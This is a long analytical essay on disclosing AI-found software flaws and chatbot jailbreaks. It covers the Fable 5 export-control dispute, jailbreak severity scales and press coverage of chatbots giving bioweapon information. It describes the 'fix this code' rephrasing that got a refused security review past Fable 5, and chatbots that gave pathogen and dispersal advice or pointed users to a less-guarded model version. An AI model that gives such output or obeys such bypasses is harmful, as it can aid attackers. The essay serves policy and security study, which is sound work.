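After an OCaml project's developers shared a security fix for discussion, a website began receiving probes for that kind of weakness within about ten minutes. Willison (2026), in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, quotes the conclusion that automated tools were monitoring public code. The probes alone don't prove this, because websites constantly receive automated attacks and the timing may be a coincidence.

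Madhavapeddy's own test is better evidence. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes his finding that his AI agents could work out the exploit "just by knowing roughly what it was about". He could therefore have attacked other people's systems well before the public patch. He knows OCaml far better than most attackers do, which must have helped him direct the agents and recognise a correct answer. Even so, the result is bad news for embargoes, because one careless remark from someone who knows about a flaw may now be enough to reveal it.

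Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at Cloudflare, measured how quickly a published patch can be turned into an exploit. He used a language model to help him build a working exploit from new security patches for React, a widely used tool for building websites. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* reports that this took him half an hour, where experienced specialists used to need days. Anand has more than a decade of experience, and his exploit could only knock a test site offline, so 30 minutes is not typical for every attacker and every flaw. Still, it shows how little time users may have to install a patch once it is public.

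Anand also says several people now often find the same flaw. In April he reported a flaw that let an online shop's customers complete purchases without paying, and learned he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. He asks how many others had found it and kept quiet. BlueHammer seems to have had several finders too, since Microsoft credited its discovery to two other researchers, according to Computer Weekly's *Microsoft hits out over irresponsible vulnerability disclosure*.

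An embargo can also end early if other people find the flaw and publish it. In May, the researcher Hyunwoo Kim agreed with Linux distributors to keep a flaw called Dirty Frag secret for five days while they prepared patches. Within hours, others who had independently found the same class of flaw published details, before any distributor had a patch ready. Microsoft confirmed attacks within 24 hours.

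Anand concludes that the 90-day disclosure deadline no longer works. His examples support Project Zero's case for shorter deadlines, but they also show that publishing before a fix has become more dangerous, because attackers need less time to use what they read. Which effect matters more depends on how many people have already found the flaw, and a lone finder usually can't know that.

Broader statistics also suggest that attackers are exploiting flaws faster. Sysdig cites figures from a project called Zero Day Clock, in which the median time before attackers exploited a flaw fell from 771 days in 2018 to hours in 2024. If the project groups flaws by year of publication, part of that fall is a statistical artifact, because the recent figures leave out slow cases that haven't happened yet. Attackers have had eight years to exploit a flaw from 2018, but only about two for one from 2024. Most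 of the fall came before today's AI agents, so AI can't be its only cause.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Hackers Exploit Critical Langflow Bug in Just 20 Hours* reports a smaller change, found by the security company Rapid7. Over the past year, the median time between a flaw's publication and its appearance in CISA's catalogue fell from 8.5 days to five. CISA may list a flaw some time after attacks on it begin. Sysdig says organisations take a median of about 20 days to install patches, so many are too slow by either set of figures.

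### The PHP leak

By October 2026, researchers using AI tools had found two critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind a large share of the world's websites. The PHP Foundation planned to release fixes under an embargo, but news got out early. Langflow and Madhavapeddy's experiment gave some reason to expect a disaster.

One of the people who leaked it was a self-employed consultant, who posted on the forum Hacker News to warn people who install PHP updates on a four-week cycle. He later apologised and said his contact had told him there was no embargo. Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic* reports that several other leaks were already circulating. The foundation brought its announcement forward by a day, and the security company Chainguard published a fix more than six hours before the announcement. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said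 he had consulted other researchers and made the fix available to everyone, not just customers.

The fixes came out on 21 October. According to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026), the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October, attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) cited no reports of mass exploitation.

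So although the target was very attractive and attackers had capable AI agents, the rumour did not lead to widespread attacks in the first five days. This may be largely because PHP's users could install a fix almost as soon as the news spread, while Langflow's users waited more than a week for one. The flaws may also have been harder to exploit on ordinary websites than on the decoys, or some victims may not have noticed the attacks. Five days is too short to rule out slower attacks, but the case counts against assuming that every early leak ends in catastrophe.

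### What would have happened without publication

Attackers clearly used what Langflow's maintainers and Nightmare Eclipse had published. That doesn't show that publication left users worse off, because nobody knows how many attacks would have happened if the details had stayed secret.

The way defenders detect attacks makes the comparison harder. Sysdig set up its Langflow decoys after the advisory, so they could not have recorded anyone using the flaw in February. Huntress recognised BlueHammer by comparing the intruder's program with the public code. By then Defender also had a detection named after the exploit, which blocked the program. An attacker who had found the same flaw privately could have used it with less chance of discovery. Publication brings new attacks, but it also helps defenders detect attacks they would otherwise have missed, so simply counting attacks before and after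 publication will tend to exaggerate the harm.

An attacker who lacks one tool may also use another. The intruder that Huntress investigated already had working login details, and without BlueHammer might have tried an older exploit or given up. The Langflow attacks look more clearly caused by publication, since attackers were scanning the internet for that flaw within a day of the advisory. But without the advisory, someone might have found the flaw a month later and attacked servers whose owners had no warning.

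Older statistical studies, which compare many flaws at once, deal with some of these problems. Vendors could collect better evidence on single flaws by running decoys from the day they receive a report. Langflow's maintainers published their advisory 19 days after Srivastava's report. If decoys had recorded attacks during that time, the maintainers would have known that secrecy was already failing and that users needed a warning at once. Recording no attacks would have been weaker evidence, because a careful attacker with a private exploit picks specific targets and has no reason to attack a decoy.

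## Fable 5: a jailbreak report seen by the government but not the public

Attackers could use the Langflow advisory and the Windows exploits because they were public. In June 2026, Amazon researchers wrote a report on a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had just released. The report reached the US government but not the public. It gave attackers nothing to use, but it led to export controls that cut off access for all of the model's users for nearly three weeks.

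Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are built on the same underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic therefore gave Mythos 5 only to a few trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work. Everyone else got Fable 5, which came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block the model's answer when a request looks like dangerous hacking.

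### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. Readers of the technical documents knew that the safeguards could fail. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that Anthropic's own model card described a jailbreak by the UK AI Security Institute. The institute took hours to make it work in a single exchange and days to extend it to longer agent tasks. That week a security researcher also publicly claimed to have broken the safeguards. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* reports Anthropic's reply that the demonstration didn't get past its classifiers.

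On Thursday night Amazon called administration officials to share its researchers' report. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* adds that at least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. On Friday officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m., according to a source at the company, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a "national security threat" without further details. A letter imposing export controls followed at about 5.30 p.m.

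The controls barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut everyone off that night. The public learned that the model was gone and that the government had ordered the controls, but not what the researchers had done. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

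### Whom Amazon told first

The published accounts don't establish whether Amazon warned Anthropic before calling the government. Kahn (2026) wrote in *‘Fix this code’* on 15 June that it was unclear when Amazon had first contacted Anthropic, and Amazon told Axios that it doesn't discuss its conversations with governments. Anthropic apparently had the paper before the controls came, because it had already asked an outside expert to read it.

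Amazon's conduct looks different depending on whether it told Anthropic or officials first. If it told Anthropic first and Anthropic dismissed the report, Amazon did what many finders do when a vendor won't listen. If it went to officials first, it gave Anthropic no chance to fix the problem or explain why it wasn't one. Either way, Amazon's researchers had only about two days between Fable 5's release and the call, unless they had early access to the model.

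The government may have had more evidence than the paper. CNAS recounts that Anthropic described the evidence against Fable 5 as "verbal", which is an odd way to describe a written paper. Axios doesn't report what the five other companies told officials.

### The only outside reader

The expert was Katie Moussouris, who designed bounties at Microsoft and now runs the security firm Luta Security. In the firm's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the paper.

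By her account, the researchers took open-source code with publicly catalogued vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted others. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus, a weaker Anthropic model, to review the code for security issues, and Fable 5 refused. They then asked the models to "fix this code". Fixing the code required finding its flaws, so this request got Fable 5 to do the review it had refused. In several manual steps, the researchers then turned the output into scripts that tested the patches.

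Moussouris concluded that this wasn't a jailbreak. Programmers need a model that can repair their code and check the repair, and she argued that removing that ability would make the model worse for defenders.

The scripts she describes could be called either routine checks or proofs of concept, because testing a patch often means trying the attack that the patch should stop. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* cites several people familiar with Amazon's concerns, who said the concerns centred on Fable 5 writing proofs of concept. Anthropic later confirmed that in one case the model had produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. These descriptions may all refer to the same output, but "a script that tests a patch" would alarm an official much less than "code that exploits a flaw".

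Anthropic chose Moussouris, and a company in a dispute has an obvious reason to pick a reader it expects to sympathise. She was well qualified and even sits on an advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which imposed the controls, but neither expertise nor working unpaid would remove that problem. If Amazon or the government had also chosen a reader, that person might have described the exploit code differently, and the public could have compared the two accounts.

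Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, and nearly 150 security professionals eventually signed it. Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had not read the paper when they signed. They did know what other AI models could do, and argued in the letter that such models had been finding bugs and writing working exploits since the previous year. This made it unlikely that Amazon had found something extraordinary, but it didn't show what Amazon had found. Moussouris wrote that the signers thought the controls did too much damage to defenders whatever the paper contained. That position would have been hard to justify if the paper had shown how to unlock everything Mythos 5 could do.

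### What weaker models could do

Anthropic published its own tests on 30 June. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 all found the vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had found for Amazon. Every model Anthropic tried, including its small, cheap Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the exploit demonstration.

The output in Amazon's report offered attackers almost nothing they couldn't already get. The tests are weaker evidence about the technique, because every model passed them and they therefore can't show whether Fable 5 could do more. Some of the flaws were already in public catalogues, and others were planted. The important security question was whether "fix this code" would also make Fable 5 find difficult flaws that weaker models miss in unfamiliar code. Anthropic wrote that the technique had exposed no abilities unique to Mythos-class models, but it described no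 test on harder code.

Outsiders never had a fair chance to test the reported jailbreak themselves. Fable 5 was offline when Moussouris made the phrase public, and it came back with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The best independent check came from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), whose researchers tested the old and new safeguards. Their verdict reached the public through Anthropic, which reports that they found both extraordinarily strong.

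The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, which is roughly the cost Moussouris had predicted.

### The government's reasons

Administration officials mostly criticised Anthropic's attitude. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, quotes a senior official who blamed the company's reaction to concerns about the release. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would not have imposed controls if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing it as isolated. Outsiders can't judge whether the company was reckless or simply asked for evidence and didn't get any unless they know what officials told it on Friday.

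The administration argued more convincingly that Mythos had set a standard no other company's model surpassed. On this view, it hardly matters that weaker models could find the same flaws. Only Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using Mythos-level hacking capabilities, and researchers had got past them within days using an ordinary request. An official who can't yet tell whether a jailbreak is minor or serious has good reason to ask for a short pause.

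But officials could have started to measure how serious the jailbreak was at once by giving the same code to another company's public model, which would have taken an afternoon. The paper may already have contained part of the comparison, since Moussouris says the researchers also tested Opus. If officials made such a comparison before sending the letter, publishing the result would have strengthened their case without helping any attacker.

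Instead, part of the argument turned to Moussouris's politics. Kahn reports that an unnamed official called her a "radical Democrat" and suggested that Anthropic's decision to consult her had made the dispute worse. If the paper had been public, her critics could have pointed to any passage she had misread.

### Telling officials and nobody else

A finder who goes to the government may still be doing the right thing. Officials can press the vendor and have specialists test a dangerous technique without revealing it to attackers. If Amazon had found a way to unlock all of Mythos 5's abilities, publishing it would have been reckless, and reporting it to the government might have been the most responsible step.

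When a report is kept secret, fewer people can find its mistakes. Will Dormann could check Nightmare Eclipse's claim about SignDrop because the exploit was public, but nobody could check Amazon's report in the same way. Although a public report can help attackers, a secret one can mislead people with the power to act on it, and everyone affected by their decision has to take the evidence on trust. In this case, those affected included security teams that had planned to use Fable 5 to repair their own software.

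Officials may not have been misled. They lifted the controls only after Anthropic added the new classifier, so the reversal doesn't prove that the original decision was wrong, and outsiders still can't tell whether it was. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* called the jailbreak minor at most while admitting to very limited knowledge of the specifics, and most commentators knew similarly little.

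Secrecy also makes a finder's influence matter more than the evidence. Shane Jones's warning about DALL-E 3 was just as hard to check, and no product was withdrawn because of it. By contrast, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, could telephone the White House. Amazon is also a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to its models, so it had several interests in the outcome, some of which conflicted. This is a reason for someone independent to check the claim before a government acts on it, though it doesn't suggest bad faith.

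Within a few days, Amazon or the government could have published a short summary of the kind of code the researchers used, how many flaws Fable 5 found, whether it wrote an exploit and whether weaker models did as well. That would have let experts judge how serious the finding was without making the prompt public. CNAS proposes a standing process in which CAISI and the National Security Agency would reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on other companies' models, assess the risk and authorise public disclosure. Such a process would be most useful if it had to publish at least its conclusions. Otherwise it would give the government better evidence but still leave the public to trust the government's judgment.

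### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

The word "jailbreak" covers very different failures, which made the June dispute harder to follow. Anthropic distinguishes jailbreaks by what they unlock. Its classifiers are meant to block clearly harmful requests, such as one for ransomware, and requests that could serve either attack or defence. They also block what Anthropic calls the safety margin, a band of requests that are probably harmless but look a little like dangerous ones.

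A minor jailbreak gets the model to answer requests inside the safety margin, or sometimes in the ambiguous area just beyond it, but not the most harmful ones. For example, someone might rephrase a blocked question about a simple bug in their own website and get help that any other model would have given. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them with a single technique, so the attacker doesn't need a new trick for each step of an attack.

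Anthropic considers Amazon's finding minor, along with every other jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by 30 June. Later testing by the safety organisation FAR.AI is consistent with there being nothing much worse. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that the testers found no universal jailbreak of the model within the scope of their work and estimates that an attacker would probably need to spend more than $14,000 to develop one.

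Whether a jailbreak counts as minor depends partly on what the vendor has chosen to block. Anthropic gave Fable 5 a wider safety margin than any earlier model, so it blocked more harmless requests that a jailbreak could unlock. A cautious vendor may therefore have more reported jailbreaks than a careless one, and readers can learn little from the news that researchers "jailbroke" a model within days unless they also know what the researchers got it to produce.

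### Scoring a jailbreak

When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back, it proposed four criteria for rating the severity of jailbreaks, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Soon afterwards it published a fuller draft with a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale from CJS-0 to CJS-4.

Capability gain measures how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available, including weaker models. The top score of 4 requires output that could do severe harm and that either matches an expert's work or greatly speeds experts up. If the score is 0, the scoring stops and the whole finding is rated CJS-0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been severe if it made a model find Log4Shell before anyone else could. The same behaviour scores 0 today because every scanner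 detects the flaw.

Breadth of capability gain counts how many different targets or kinds of attack the technique works for. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.

Ease of weaponisation measures how much work remains before a real attack once an attacker has the technique. A jailbreak that succeeds on the first try scores higher than one that takes skilled prompting and many attempts. Skill here means skill with language models, while capability gain covers whether the output would help an expert hacker.

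Discoverability measures how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A technique gets the full score if it is public or so easy to find that it might as well be. It gets 0 if finding it takes months of specialist work, or if a trusted finder is keeping it confidential.

Anthropic adds the four scores and converts the total into a level, with each level several times more serious than the one below. Its staff can raise the result, for example when no fix is likely soon, but can't lower it. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) lists a publicly shared prompt that disables the safeguards for many kinds of attack as an example of CJS-4, the top of the scale, and a textbook demonstration of a common website flaw as an example of CJS-0, the bottom.

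The table applies the criteria to Amazon's finding. The scores are the writer's estimates, not Anthropic's, and are based on what Anthropic and Moussouris have said about the paper.

| Criterion | Writer's estimate | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0 | Weaker public models found the same flaws and wrote the same exploit demonstration |
| Breadth | Low | The request worked on several flaws, but for one kind of task |
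| Ease of weaponisation | Medium | The wording took no skill, but the researchers needed several manual steps afterwards |
| Discoverability | 0 while confidential, full once public | Moussouris published the phrase in mid-June |

With no capability gain, the finding is CJS-0 and the other rows don't count. They would count if a test on harder code showed that the request let Fable 5 find flaws that other models miss.

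In the last row, discoverability goes from nothing to the maximum after Moussouris's post, although the technique itself did not change. That would be a real increase in danger for a jailbreak that took a specialist months to develop, and a finder should count it as a reason against publishing. For "fix this code", the increase is mostly an artefact of the scoring. Programmers type requests like that every day, so the technique should arguably have had the full score from the day of release, and keeping it secret protected very little.

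This criterion could also work against finders who wait to publish. If a vendor uses the scale to decide what to repair first, a jailbreak that its finder keeps confidential will rank below an identical one posted online, and so will be repaired later. Giving a confidential jailbreak a zero also means assuming that nobody else will find the technique, which is risky because several people often discover the same flaw. It would be better to score how hard the technique is to find independently and to treat the finder's silence as temporary.

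Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* raises two further objections. The draft ignores where the model is running, although a jailbreak of a customer-service chatbot is far less dangerous than the same jailbreak of an agent that can change a company's live systems. People will also doubt a severity scale owned by the companies whose models it rates. Anthropic wrote its criteria just after a dispute in which those criteria would have supported its side. Capability gain is still the right thing to measure first, but someone other than the vendor should measure it.

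The industry has since moved towards a common scale, though not one independent of it. In November the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google DeepMind, released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework. It uses four very similar criteria, each scored from 0 to 3, and again gives capability gain the most weight. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* notes that the forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the system before then.

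### Whether finders may publish

Anthropic also opened an unpaid HackerOne programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, report that anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a non-disclosure agreement. The programme does let finders publish once they have coordinated the timing with Anthropic, and they may tell other vendors whose models have the same weakness.

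These terms are much better than an open-ended promise of silence, but a finder still has to agree on the timing with the vendor. A fixed deadline would help if they disagreed. The right to warn other vendors is especially useful for a technique as general as Amazon's.

The programme covers only cybersecurity. For jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Anthropic runs a separate bounty that researchers must apply to join. Participants may not disclose a jailbreak, even after Anthropic has fixed it, unless the company expressly agrees. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the difference between the programmes reflects outside pressure rather than the severity of the risk, since the more open one appeared only after the government had forced Fable 5 offline. As with OpenAI's biological bounty, the danger of such weapons justifies keeping prompts and answers secret,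 but it does not justify preventing researchers from saying how long a jailbreak took to fix once the fix is in place.

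## Chatbots and biological weapons: what scientists and newspapers left out

Amazon's report on Fable 5 concerned code that weaker models could also write. Chatbots' answers to questions about biological weapons are potentially far more dangerous, and two newspapers investigated them in 2026. In April, The New York Times reported on conversations in which scientists had tested chatbots. In July, The Wall Street Journal reported on ordinary ChatGPT users who had asked about weapons and poisons. The public learned much more from either report than it did about Amazon's, but each newspaper had to decide how much of the conversations to print.

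### Why a chatbot's answer differs from a software bug

Cursor's users could take precautions once Mindgard had warned them, but learning how to make a pathogen doesn't help newspaper readers protect themselves from it. They can press the company or their elected representatives to act, and for that they need to know only that a chatbot gives dangerous answers.

The possible harm is also much greater, because an effective biological weapon could kill millions of people. But biological attacks since 1970 have been few and fairly small, and most experts think a major catastrophe remains unlikely, according to The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026).

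Someone who finds a jailbreak has to decide whether to publish the prompt and whether to publish the chatbot's answer. Publishing the prompt does less harm once the vendor has blocked it. But a working method for making a weapon still works after the chatbot stops giving it out, so no change the vendor makes to the chatbot makes the answer safe to publish. A finder who would publish a software exploit after 90 days may therefore have good reason never to publish a chatbot's instructions for a weapon.

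### What The New York Times printed

Scientists, including some whom AI companies had enlisted to look for catastrophic risks, gave the Times transcripts of more than a dozen chatbot conversations. The newspaper showed the transcripts to seven specialists in virology and biosecurity. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told the Times that some of the strategies for spreading infection were "remarkably creative and realistic".

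The companies also had a chance to respond. Google said its own biologists had assessed the Gemini chats, so it must have seen them or a close description. The article doesn't say how much of the material each company saw or how long before publication.

The Times printed no protocols. It described most of the chats in a line or two, quoted a few phrases, and named the chatbots where its sources were free to do so. Some of those lines still revealed more than necessary. Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert, told the paper that the main problem for experienced attackers may be turning a virus into a weapon rather than making it, and that chats with logistical details could help skilled biologists refine their plans. If he is right, even the outline of an idea can be sensitive, and the article outlined the chat it used to illustrate his point. This probably helped nobody much, but the paper could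 have written only that a chatbot had suggested a way to spread a biological agent, and readers would have lost nothing useful. Concrete examples are harder to dismiss than vague ones, as Shane Jones found with DALL-E 3, but the article had less need of them because seven outside experts had already read the transcripts.

The reporters also ran their own tests. They tried a standard jailbreak on ChatGPT and reported that it had discussed a lethal virus, but they did not print the prompt. When they asked Claude about a threat to agriculture, it refused and suggested continuing with an older version, which then answered in detail. Printing this told readers how to get past the refusal. But Claude suggested the older version to anyone who asked, so secrecy would have protected very little, and publication let outsiders question Anthropic's deliberate decision. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety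 leader at the company, said that older models were less likely to provide harmful information.

### What the scientists held back

David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, tested an unreleased chatbot for its maker in the summer of 2025. The chatbot explained how to make a pathogen more dangerous and how to release it, including details he hadn't thought to ask for. Relman asked the Times to withhold the pathogen's name and other specifics because he feared inspiring an attack. He also declined to name the chatbot, because he had signed a confidentiality agreement with the company. The company added some safeguards after his tests, but he considered them insufficient.

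Leaving out the pathogen protected the public, but keeping the company anonymous mainly protected the company. An attacker can try all the leading chatbots in an afternoon without knowing which one Relman tested, whereas a journalist or legislator needs the name to ask the company what it has changed since. Relman was right to keep the promise he made in return for access to the model. The company could have let him name it at little risk to anyone, and his opinion that its safeguards were inadequate is a strong reason it should have.

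Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, named the products and gave the Times conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. He held back others he considered too dangerous to share. Esvelt has consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI and has been giving such warnings for years. In 2023 he used ChatGPT to help plan how to assemble a deadly pathogen, then packed the unassembled ingredients in a box, which a colleague took to a White House meeting. Officials there could see how far the chatbot's advice had taken him without anyone publishing a recipe.

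He and other scientists worry that press coverage could give attackers a road map, but they hope it will also push companies to make their products safer. Esvelt thinks companies can't fix problems that no expert has pointed out to them. He would also like companies to withhold a wider range of biological information from everyone except approved users.

A third scientist, from the American Midwest, named the product but stayed anonymous because he feared professional reprisals. He had asked Google's Deep Research tool for a protocol for making a virus that once caused a pandemic, and received an 8,000-word answer. He told the Times that it contained errors but could still have significantly helped someone with bad intentions. Because the Times could name the tool, Google had to respond, and it said that its newest models would no longer answer that request. Nobody can get a similar response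 about the chatbot Relman tested, because it remains unnamed.

### What The Wall Street Journal added

The Journal's sources said that hundreds of real users around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons. Pearl (2026), in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, lists those sources as current and former employees of the major AI companies, policy advisers, and researchers who study biological weapons. OpenAI told the Journal that most of the questions were about poisons.

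The Journal reported that biology and terrorism experts reviewed the exchanges and judged some answers "deadly accurate", but it attributed this to unnamed people familiar with the matter. This is weaker evidence than the Times offered, because readers don't know who the experts were or how many answers they judged that way. The figure of "hundreds" is also a poor measure of the risk of mass death, because it counts people who asked, mostly about poisons, rather than people who received a workable plan for a weapon.

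The Journal's reporting on OpenAI's decisions is more useful. The company closed the users' accounts but did not tell the authorities. It said it refers cases to the police when it considers them credible, real-world dangers. Herald Business notes that no US law requires AI companies to report such questions. According to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, OpenAI internally rated GPT-5 high-risk in the summer of 2025 and lowered the rating that autumn, although employees kept finding problematic answers. Executives also reportedly told staff that the models shouldn't refuse too often, because refusals would hinder health researchers.

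None of these facts helps anyone make a weapon, and a legislator would need them to decide whether companies should have a duty to report. The Journal also named some of the agents users had asked about, which added little. Unlike Mindgard with the Cursor flaw, an editor here could cut all the dangerous detail and still print the most important findings.

It isn't clear whether the Journal showed OpenAI the exchanges before publication. That matters less than it would for most flaws, because OpenAI had known about these answers for months and had already acted against the accounts.

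### Plausible text and the ability to act

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google told the Times that the chats didn't contain enough detail to let someone cause harm. Sanderford said there was "an enormous difference" between plausible-sounding text and what a person would need to act. Google said the information in Esvelt's Gemini chats was publicly available.

Jasper Götting of the biosecurity organisation SecureBio has an answer to the last point. He told Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that getting all the information in one reply is very different from searching for the pieces and probably failing to find them. Sanderford's argument is harder to answer, because the seven experts could judge only the quality of the text from a transcript, not whether a beginner could follow it in a laboratory.

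Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested that directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use chatbots and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to use. The scientists who assessed the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

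Three of the tasks formed the core of the process. Four people with chatbots (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed all three, so there was no sign that AI helped novices finish them. The chatbot group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in keeping cells alive and growing, where 69% succeeded with chatbots and 55% without, but that gap could have arisen by chance.

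This result supports the companies, and it should also make readers more cautious about the experts' reactions to the transcripts. Before the trial, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 people with strong forecasting records to predict the outcome (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). According to Hong and colleagues, the forecasters expected 27% of participants to complete the core tasks with chatbots and 12% without. Both figures were too high, and the large benefit they implied did not appear. Experts reading a chatbot's answer may forget that beginners, unlike them, don't know which parts to trust or what to ask next.

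The Times gave this kind of research only one sentence, far into its article. Readers needed more to judge how dangerous the chats were, and more detail about the research would not have helped an attacker.

### The limits of the trial

So few people finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If chatbots had doubled a novice's odds of finishing, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the difference. Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical one. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62. The trial is therefore decent evidence against a very large benefit in mid-2025, but it provides little evidence for or against a moderate one.

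The trial also left out parts of a real attack, which made the work easier for both groups. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they practised the steps separately instead of carrying out one project from start to finish. The companies had switched off their safety classifiers for the trial, so the results don't depend on how well those classifiers work.

The age of the models is a more serious limitation. Participants began with models such as OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude 4, and got GPT-5 only in the later weeks. The trial is a fair comparison for Relman's conversation, which took place that same summer, but a poor guide to the models people use in December 2026.

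How quickly the result goes out of date depends on why the novices failed. Better chatbots might not help them much if they mainly lacked manual skill, but could help more if they were held back by bad advice. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models often gave answers that "looked plausible but were wrong". Homeland Security News Wire reports that SecureBio and the RAND Corporation later analysed the participants' transcripts and also found frequent incorrect advice. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes, so part of what held the novices back in 2025 may already be gone.

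AI was already a large help on tasks that people can do at a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with access to models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The models working alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests that the novices weren't making full use of them.

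Nobody seems to have repeated the laboratory trial with current models. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, describes a study in which novices used either the company's new model or an existing one to write a plan for reconstructing a virus. The study involved no laboratory work and was too small to give a statistically significant result. Part of the problem is that new models come out so quickly. Four frontier models were released during the 2025 trial, according to METR (2026), an evaluation group whose researcher Luca Righetti helped to run the trial.

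Righetti also stresses that the trial addressed only one danger, a novice learning to do laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and check the answers. Some of the suspicious users found so far have training. Indian police arrested a physician in August 2025 and accused him of preparing a toxin for a terrorist attack. An investigator told the Times that the physician had sought advice from ChatGPT and Google's AI-powered search. OpenAI replied that, judging by public reports, he had looked for information already available online. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had stopped several scientists from using its models for work that could have helped develop biological weapons. Volz reports in *Anthropic says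 it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that the company couldn't tell whether the research was legitimate.

The trial therefore doesn't justify printing the chats. It didn't study trained biologists, the readers most able to use a detailed answer, and a printed answer will still be available when people have better AI models to explain it.

### How far catastrophic harm justifies withholding

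Suppose that printing one chat in full added a one in 100,000 chance of an attack that kills a million people. That would mean ten deaths on average, which a more vivid article can't justify. These numbers are invented, but they show why an editor can reasonably cut a passage that will almost certainly never hurt anyone. The worst outcome is far worse than with most software flaws, and printing the full text gives readers no extra protection.

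The same arithmetic can also be used to justify withholding too much. Nobody can measure a probability as small as one in 100,000, and someone who wants to suppress a story can always say that it might contribute to a catastrophe. Knowing that OpenAI lowered GPT-5's risk rating, for example, doesn't bring anyone closer to making a biological weapon, even though the fact is loosely related to such weapons. The argument supports cutting only details that would make an attacker's work easier.

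People who keep quiet can also make a catastrophe more likely, if a company leaves weak safeguards in place because no outsider knows about them. Relman thought the unnamed company's safeguards were still inadequate after he reported the problem privately. If he was right, private reporting was not enough, and the size of the possible harm was a reason both to publish a warning and to leave the pathogen out of it.

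### The bird flu papers

Scientists had argued over a similar decision in 2011 and 2012. Ron Fouchier's laboratory in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so it could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a model for human flu. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* notes that H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but did not spread from person to person. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

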